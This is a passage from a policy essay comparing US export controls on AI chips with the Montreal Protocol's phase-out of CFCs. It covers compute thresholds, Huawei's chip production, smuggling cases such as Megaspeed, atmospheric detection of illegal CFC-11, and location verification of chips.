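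backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. If a cluster too small to notice can train a dangerous model, counting chips won't find it. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶. And 10²⁶ operations is hardly a small job. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s, more than 40 times the November limit.

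The sixfold figure may also exaggerate how quickly small clusters become dangerous. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs most. In Davidson's invented example, a new design saves a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If real algorithms behave like this, a developer with few chips gains less from the same discovery than one with many.

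Making the discoveries also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. By that formula, a laboratory that loses half its chips slows down by about 27 per cent, and one that loses three-quarters by 46 per cent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, also treats computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. But a laboratory short of chips can copy a published method without repeating the experiments behind it.

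Chips still matter, but the total a developer has matters more than the score of any one chip, and the American rules are mostly based on that score.

It is also unclear whether a fixed limit should rise or fall over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds, while Anthropic wants to lower one threshold. The disagreement comes from what the threshold is for. A limit meant to keep a rival behind can rise as the leader moves ahead, and BIS justified its January 2026 change by the need to maintain American "technological superiority". But BIS justified the November rule as a way to keep anyone from building a model that helps with weapons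 or cyberattacks, and for that purpose the limit has to fall as algorithms improve.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute limits only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a proper evaluation, and updating the limits as the technology changes. Export licensing can work in a similar way, with officials using TPP to select which sales to review and then deciding each case on the buyer's identity and plans.

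AI developers are looking for measures closer to what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. An export control couldn't use it anyway, because there is no loss to measure until the buyer has trained a model on the chip.

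## Is there a harmless substitute for advanced chips?

CFC users wanted cold food and clean circuit boards and hardly cared which chemical they used to get them, so the Montreal Protocol could phase out CFCs without depriving people of either. US export controls are meant to deny China the computing power that AI chips supply, so any substitute good enough to satisfy a Chinese developer would defeat the controls.

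### How industry replaced CFCs

Most CFC users never moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Andersen and colleagues describe what these users did instead, which was often cheap and fairly ordinary.

Before 1974, deodorants, hairsprays and similar aerosols caused about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to hydrocarbon propellants, or to pumps, sticks and roll-ons, which need no propellant. The industry calls pumps, sticks and roll-ons "not-in-kind" replacements because they do the job in a different way. Hydrocarbons cost less than CFCs but catch fire easily, so Mexican companies filled their cans in open-air buildings, where the wind dispersed any leak. The new cans also weighed less, and customers assumed the valves had leaked, so the Mexican government had to advertise the real reason.

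American makers of foam food packaging agreed to give up CFCs within a year. They switched first to HCFC-22, one of the milder hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), and then to hydrocarbons. Electronics companies had used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering. In 1988 AT&T announced a water-based substitute. Other companies developed solder that needed no washing, partly inspired by engineers at Ford's São Paulo factory, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants.

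About 90 per cent of halon emissions came from testing fire-fighting equipment and training firefighters. Fire services and armed forces could stop most of these emissions before anyone had a substitute chemical. Airlines have been much slower to switch because large surpluses of halon meant they didn't need to.

Cars did need a new refrigerant, HFC-134a. Carmakers jointly promised to adopt it before regulators had approved it and before anyone produced it commercially, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants. Meanwhile, garages bought more than $2 billion of equipment in one year to recover and reuse the old refrigerant.

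Replacing CFCs cost less than most forecasts had predicted. In a 1997 review of environmental rules, the economist Hart Hodges found that industry had expected the switch to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, but it added $40 to $400. The US government estimated in 1988 that halving CFC use would cost an average of $3.55 a kilogram. By 1993, its estimate for ending CFC use entirely was $2.45 a kilogram. One likely reason is that forecasters had mostly estimated the cost of new chemicals, but most users found other ways to replace CFCs.

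Some of the substitutes were harmful too. HCFCs still contain chlorine, which HFCs don't, and both are greenhouse gases. A kilogram of HCFC-22 warms the climate 1,750 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, though this is far less than the 10,200 times for CFC-12. The treaty's members brought forward the end of HCFCs in 2007 and agreed to cut HFCs as well in 2016. Andersen and colleagues think the members could have avoided part of the problem, since some of the treaty's expert committees favoured fluorocarbons over hydrocarbons that would have worked. But they also cite an estimate that by 2010 the treaty's phase-out was preventing warming equal to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five or six times the first target of the Kyoto climate treaty.

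### Why this doesn't carry over to chips

CFCs damaged the ozone layer through their chlorine, which no customer wanted for its own sake. Each successful substitute made the treaty easier to keep. Once engineers could provide refrigeration without chlorine, a government that joined had only to accept some extra cost, which the Multilateral Fund could pay for poorer countries. Producers with replacements to sell also wanted the rules enforced.

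The US government worries about what China could do with computing power, so the service that advanced chips provide is also the supposed harm. A Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's would restore the computing power that the controls took away, and would put further supply outside US control.

A harmless substitute would have to do ordinary work, such as recommending videos or reading medical scans, but be of little use for frontier AI. Nvidia's H20 was in effect an attempt at this, but it proved very good at running advanced models. Supervised rental of advanced chips comes closer, because the owner can cut a customer off, but it leaves the customer dependent on a foreign company. China has mostly looked for substitutes that free it from that dependence.

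### Huawei's Ascend chips

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. The current model, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers by Huawei's rating, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. Huawei says each generation will double the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

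| Chip | On sale | TPP | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 32,000 | 2.0 |

If Huawei keeps to its plan, its 2027 chip will match one that Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei's 950 scores lower than its 910C, which joins two processors in one package, but the 950 supports the shorter number formats that developers now favour and the 910C doesn't. Huawei has been beating its own timetable. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the 960 will arrive three quarters early.

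Peddie also notes Huawei's admission that supply can't keep up with demand, which is the larger weakness. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has grown since. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed source who expects Huawei to make hundreds of thousands of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, in 2026. If that means 900,000, the year's output equals about 456,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped six times as much in the last three months of 2025. This comparison leaves out Huawei's other chips and those of smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, but it would take a very large number of them to close the gap.

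Huawei said at its annual conference in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A full supernode holds 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would have the arithmetic speed of about 300,000 H100s. Some of the silicon may not be Chinese, since in 2024 TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside an earlier Ascend chip. TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had ordered the processor.

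The best-known buyer is DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. In theory, these chips could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. But Bloomberg's sources say DeepSeek currently plans to use them only to run finished models, and it has relied on Nvidia chips for training even after trying Huawei's. Even on fast chips, a training run can fail because of unreliable hardware or immature software. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had both problems with Ascend chips.

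### Printing fine circuits with older machines

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, can't buy EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with DUV ones. A standard formula shows why it has to:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on how refined the process is. In practice, about 0.28 is a good value for k. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the disc to reach an aperture of 1.35. Their narrowest line is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 40 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines of about 11.5 nanometres. A foundry can print one set of lines with DUV and then another set in the gaps, which reduces the effective width to 20 nanometres, and repeating the process reduces it to 10.

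The losses from extra passes add up quickly. Suppose a design has 20 very fine layers and each pass ruins 1 per cent of the chips. About 82 per cent of the chips survive with one EUV pass per layer, compared with 55 per cent with three DUV passes. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of the processors for the Ascend 910C worked, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent. Despite this improvement, SMIC still needs more machine time and discs than TSMC for each good chip.

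China is also trying to make the machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun producing immersion DUV machines, with limited commercial use to follow. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is unimpressed by such announcements, and told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China claimed a machine of this general type some years ago and that Ahn has yet to hear of it in mass production. A good test will be whether SMIC chooses the Chinese machines while it can still get its ASML machines serviced.

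EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a claimed 90 per cent of its parts made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts. ASML's first machines for mass production used about 250 watts to print 125 discs an hour, and output rises roughly in line with power, so a machine with a 15-watt source would print seven or eight. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years, but ASML's supplier took about six years to go from a similar power to 250 watts, and the light source is only one part of the machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly assembled a complete prototype machine, but it had made no working chips by late 2025.

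The experts Jo spoke to doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect that the announcements serve other purposes, such as attracting state money or persuading Washington that its restrictions are futile. They could be too pessimistic, since China can copy what ASML had to discover. Still, nothing China has shown in public would let it replace EUV machines this decade.

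### Memory

The main limit on Chinese chip output is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies can no longer buy freely abroad. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, planned to begin limited production of an advanced type, HBM3E, by the end of 2026. Two people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put its yield at only 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for SK Hynix, the market leader. If both companies spent the same on each attempt, a working stack would cost CXMT between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much. CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like the older HBM3 in tests.

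Low yields can improve quickly, though. If all the losses came from 12 bonding steps, a 25 per cent yield at CXMT would mean that each step succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent at SK Hynix. Raising CXMT's rate to 95 per cent would more than double its output of working stacks without any new machines.

Huawei says it designed the memory in its Ascend 950 itself. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, points out that Huawei hasn't named a manufacturer and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. The memory may come from an undisclosed Chinese producer, or it may use parts bought abroad. The difference matters a good deal because a stockpile of foreign parts would run out.

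Rising prices are evidence of the shortage. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, and Reuters reports increases of 20 to 50 per cent by four Chinese chip designers, including Huawei. Some Chinese companies buy HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price.

### More chips, or less computing

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Ascend 950 supernode can join up to 8,192 chips, and ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that a single hop between them takes 200 nanoseconds, a tenth of the usual delay. Measured by TPP, the whole system equals about 1,640 of Nvidia's B200s. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reports that the next generation will move data optically, with the optical parts mounted close to the processors, and that Huawei says the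 system will train models of up to 10 trillion parameters.

Clustering chips uses a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that the 910C supernode was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's best rack of the time but used around four times the power. China can probably supply that power, because it builds power stations quickly. But a developer still needs the chips. Clustering lets 8,192 of them work on one problem, but it doesn't increase the number that SMIC and the memory makers can supply.

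Efficient training gets more out of a fixed supply of chips. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every parameter for each token would have taken 18 times as many. A model that did so would probably have been better, so the true saving is smaller. Chatham House also credits DeepSeek's careful use of memory and its synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

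With such savings, the same number of chips now produces better models. The savings do less to help DeepSeek catch up with American laboratories, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and those laboratories can use them with far more chips.

### Do the controls spur Chinese chipmaking?

Much of China's chip industry is older than the controls, although Jensen Huang and many other critics say that the controls created the industry they were meant to hold back. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. Officials set a goal of producing 70 per cent of the chips China needed within ten years, but the country missed it by a wide margin. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip, made by TSMC, in 2019. TechInsights found in 2022 that SMIC had been selling a 7-nanometre chip since the previous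 year, so SMIC had learned to make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines before the October 2022 rules.

The investment fund offers a crude test of whether the controls spurred China's chip effort. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, increases of 47 per cent and then 69 per cent. Growth sped up after 2022, as critics of the controls would expect, but it was already fast. The 2019 round also came under American pressure, because Washington had just put Huawei on its Entity List. There is a better case that American policy as a whole spurred the effort than that the October 2022 controls did, since so much of the effort came earlier.

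The biggest change after 2022 was in the market. Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and Chinese foundries had preferred foreign tools. The export controls pushed both towards domestic suppliers, who gained revenue and, more importantly, customers willing to put up with faults and report them. The ozone treaty helped the makers of CFC substitutes in much the same way.

Beijing then also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials urged companies not to buy it. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip made for China. Later that year the government reportedly told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. When the United States opened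 the way to sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked it at first, but Beijing later approved some purchases. By June, Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate sales of chips for AI servers in China.

Both sides can cite Beijing's restrictions on American chips. If Beijing keeps the chips out to protect Huawei, it presumably believes they would hurt Huawei, as Huang says. But the restrictions also mean that lifting export controls would not automatically return the Chinese market to Nvidia, and that some of Huawei's growth comes from Chinese policy. The exceptions for the H200 suggest that Chinese officials also know how short of computing power their companies are.

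Blocking Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, but blocking EUV lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. While supply is the bottleneck, more demand mainly raises prices, as Chinese chipmakers' customers have seen in 2026. Selling H200s to China today would therefore take few sales from Huawei and mostly add to China's total supply of chips. Over several years the effect could reverse, because Huawei can spend the profits from higher prices on new capacity and engineers.

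To show that the controls have slowed China overall, supporters need evidence that its industry would have done better with foreign tools. CXMT provides a fairly good comparison. It has become the world's fourth-largest supplier of ordinary memory, with 10 per cent of revenue, but is at least one generation behind in HBM, where the controls are tighter. HBM is also harder to make, though, so a newcomer might have struggled with it anyway. Critics need to show that China has progressed faster since 2022 than its earlier trend suggested, and that it did so in the tools and chips the controls cover. Their strongest evidence would be a Chinese DUV machine in regular use at SMIC, or HBM yields close to Korean ones. For now the controls seem to have strengthened both China's determination to make its own chips and the domestic market for them, while reducing the number it can make. People's judgements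 about which effect is larger depend mostly on how many years ahead they look.

### The effect on Chinese models

Finke estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months. Any such estimate depends on the tests used and covers only released models, so it is weak evidence about the models American laboratories haven't released.

Seven months is a shorter lag than the chip shortage alone might suggest. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a laboratory with equally good methods but a tenth of its rival's computing power for training would need log 10 ÷ log 6 years, or about 15 months, to match what its rival can do today. By the same formula, a seven-month lag implies a little over a third of the rival's computing power. Either the leading Chinese developers have more chips for training than China's total supply suggests,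 which smuggling and rental abroad would help to explain, or they make up the difference in some other way.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it had received less training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the company's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Companies in Lin's position have some reason to exaggerate, since it is more comfortable to blame a lack of chips than a lack of ideas. But DeepSeek's order for Huawei chips fits their account. The company wants more than the 160,000 it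 has planned for, and even those may take more than a year to arrive.

Distillation may explain part of how they keep up. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar text. A model that learns to reason by trial and error has to generate many failed attempts for each success. The student skips most of those attempts because it learns from solutions the teacher has already found.

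In 2025, DeepSeek published the results of two ways of improving a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. Trial and error brought its score on a hard mathematics competition to 47 per cent. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with DeepSeek's own R1 model, brought the score to 72.6 per cent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly a four-thousandth of what it took to train V3. That figure is slightly misleading, because it leaves out the large amount of computation already used in the smaller model's first stage of training.

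DeepSeek owned both models in that experiment, whereas the dispute is about its use of American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and its terms of use forbid distillation to build a competitor. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It is very hard for outsiders to tell deliberate distillation from accidental use of such answers. Measuring how much distillation has narrowed the gap would require an experiment like DeepSeek's, in which the same model is trained with and without the American outputs. No company has published one.

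The chip controls don't stop distillation, because the student model's developer needs only an account with the teacher model's owner. The owner's main defence is to spot and block suspicious customers. But distillation can't replace chips entirely. A student model tends to follow its teacher and seldom gets far ahead of it. Its developer also needs chips to serve users, because running a distilled model takes as much computing power as running any other model of the same size.

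## Can anyone verify where the chips end up?

Smuggled chips may help explain why Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, but nobody knows how many there are. The Montreal Protocol had a similar problem, because illegally made CFCs don't appear in any government's figures. But CFCs eventually escape into the air, where scientists in any country can measure them.

### How the ozone treaty checks its members

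Article 7 of the Protocol gives governments nine months after the end of each year to report that year's figures. The system depends on governments knowing what happens in their own countries. The Stimson Center notes that late reports and unverified data have been problems, although the UN agencies that run the Multilateral Fund's projects can confirm some of the figures.

Smugglers exposed the weakness of these reports in the 1990s. Rich countries were ending CFC production while Russia and the developing countries still made large amounts. By 1995 the United States taxed CFCs at $5.35 a pound, several times what the chemicals had cost. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which the limits didn't cover, or declared that a cargo was only passing through a country, then sold it there. The UN Environment Programme later estimated the illegal trade at 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year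 in the mid-1990s. In Miami, customs officers reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value.

The treaty's members responded in 1997 by requiring every country to license imports and exports of the chemicals, including used and recycled ones. Licensing creates two records of the same shipment. If one country licenses exports of 500 tonnes to another, and the second reports imports of only 300, somebody has to account for the other 200.

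An Implementation Committee of ten member countries reviews the data and follows up on missed targets. According to the Stimson Center, governments report their own failures to the committee and can ask for more time and help, and the prospect of being named in public encourages them to comply. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss that year's deadline for ending CFC production. Other countries then helped pay to close its plants, and production stopped in 2000.

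None of this would catch a factory that its own government doesn't know about or chooses to hide. To detect those, the treaty relies on two scientific networks that sample the air around the world. The US agency NOAA runs one, and universities and institutes in several countries run the other, called AGAGE, so no government controls both.

### The CFC-11 case

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and legal production for most uses ended in 2010. But in 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature*, based on air samples, that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

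Scientists can't see emissions directly, so they calculate them:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys 1/52 of it each year, or about 106,000 tonnes. If the total falls by 52,000 tonnes in a year, emissions were about 54,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 39,000, emissions were about 67,000. Some emissions were expected from old foam and refrigerators, which slowly leak CFC-11, but these leaks should have been shrinking.

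Changes in winds can also slow the decline of CFC-11 by altering how quickly it reaches the stratosphere, where it breaks down. Montzka's team therefore looked for other evidence of new emissions. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a new source in the north raises the level there first, and the team found that the gap between north and south had widened. In Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases that suggested it had come from eastern Asia. The team concluded that winds might explain part of the slowdown but not all.

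A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of the winds that had carried the air there. If the level jumps whenever the wind has crossed one region, that region is probably the source. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, which was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers couldn't locate the rest because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

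The table gives the central estimates in thousands of tonnes a year. The 2019 estimates come from two later papers, one by Montzka's team and one by Sunyoung Park and colleagues.

| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 54 (2002–2012) | 6.4 (2008–2012) |
| During the rise | 67 (2014–2016) | 13.4 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52 | 5.0 |

Air measurements could not identify the companies responsible, but the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, did so in 2018. Eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand companies that year and reported finding CFC-11 at only about ten. Whatever the true number, emissions fell soon afterwards, and both research teams thought illegal production had fallen sharply.

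The cheating went unnoticed for about five years, and it took roughly another year to see it decline. Some of the damage will last because much of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside foam in buildings. Montzka's team estimated that the world's stock of CFC-11 still to escape had grown by 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Even so, air measurements revealed a violation that was missing from every official report.

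### Who records a chip on its way to a data centre

Chips should be easier to track than a gas because they are expensive solid objects and many carry serial numbers. Several companies record each chip before it is used.

| Step | Who keeps the record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Foundry, such as TSMC | How many discs it made for each designer |
| Packaging | Packaging company | How many finished chips it shipped |
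| First sale | Designer, such as Nvidia | The server maker or distributor that bought them |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and its buyer |
| Export | Exporter and customs | Value, type of goods and declared destination |
| Use | Data-centre operator | What it has installed and who uses it |

No government office combines these records into one account. BIS can demand them during an investigation, but it needs to suspect a violation first. The records also get worse towards the end of the supply chain. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but a chip may pass through several resellers before it reaches a data centre, and each reseller knows only its own supplier and customer.

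Some chips are sold within the United States before being exported, and a domestic sale normally needs no export licence. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to find out who their customers are, including whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country owns or controls them. Foundries and packaging companies must also presume that certain advanced chips are on the control list unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, they have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer isn't approved. These duties produce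 better records, but companies that profit from the sales hold most of them.

BIS can also carry out end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. In 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers deal with every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to chemicals. If five of a region's 100 data centres had passed on their chips and an officer had time to visit ten at random, the chance of visiting at least one of the five would be about 42 per cent.

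Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence when it named five countries as diversion risks. BIS also did not say how it would judge whether the new licences were working, which will be hard to tell without an estimate of how many chips were being diverted before the rule.

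### How many chips reach China illegally?

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had no shipping records, so they relied on press reports, smugglers' claims and other indirect evidence. The *Financial Times* drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade that same year. It concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's controlled chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20.

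Court cases provide firmer evidence, but only about the people who were caught. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). In a separate case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on accusations of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

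The Super Micro case makes the lowest estimates look doubtful. At roughly $35,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server, the $2.5 billion in this one alleged scheme would buy about 70,000 chips, half the median estimate for all of 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because the scheme began around October 2023 and may not have moved all the chips planned. But the Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, and it would be surprising if prosecutors had found most of the trade.

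A total of 140,000 chips is large for China, since BIS thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in all of 2025. It equals only about 5 per cent of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of that year.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to find out where chips are. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company that same month and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took charge of a criminal investigation, which was still open in November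 2026.

Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence, but issued a warning for giving inaccurate information, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The company says its business is lawful.

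On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion in the rule but did not state that any had taken place. One of the six is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

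After more than two years, the US government has not said publicly whether any of Megaspeed's chips went to China, or how many. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A census could answer much of the question if an independent inspector matched the serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records, though it would have been far more useful before the dispute began.

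### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let a chip help to prove where it is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

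greatest possible distance = delay × speed of light ÷ 2

A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of that computer. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through optical fibre. The chip is therefore outside China, however its owner has set up the network.

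A slow reply proves much less, because a delay of 40 milliseconds might mean that the chip is in China, that the network is busy, or that the signal took a roundabout route. The method also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a computer there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. Governments would need many measuring computers, some of them very close to the data centres.

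A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond. A missing response is a reason to send an inspector, but it can also have an innocent cause, since chips break down and some customers keep their systems off the internet for security. The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so it can't detect a Chinese company that rents it from abroad. And it works only while the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could respond in the chip's place from somewhere else.

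Nvidia has argued that building hidden controls into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. In August 2025 it published a statement rejecting "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. This objection is stronger against kill switches than against location checks, since a chip can sign a number for a location check without letting anyone turn it off. But any added software can have flaws, and foreign buyers may not believe that an American-made tracker does nothing besides report a chip's location.

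The industry also doubts the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him they could track the chips, though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account.

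In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia will now require it of non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software can track chips for US government audits. The requirement covers customers like Megaspeed, but it would not affect a smuggler who buys through a company that is not a neocloud.

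### The Chip Security Act

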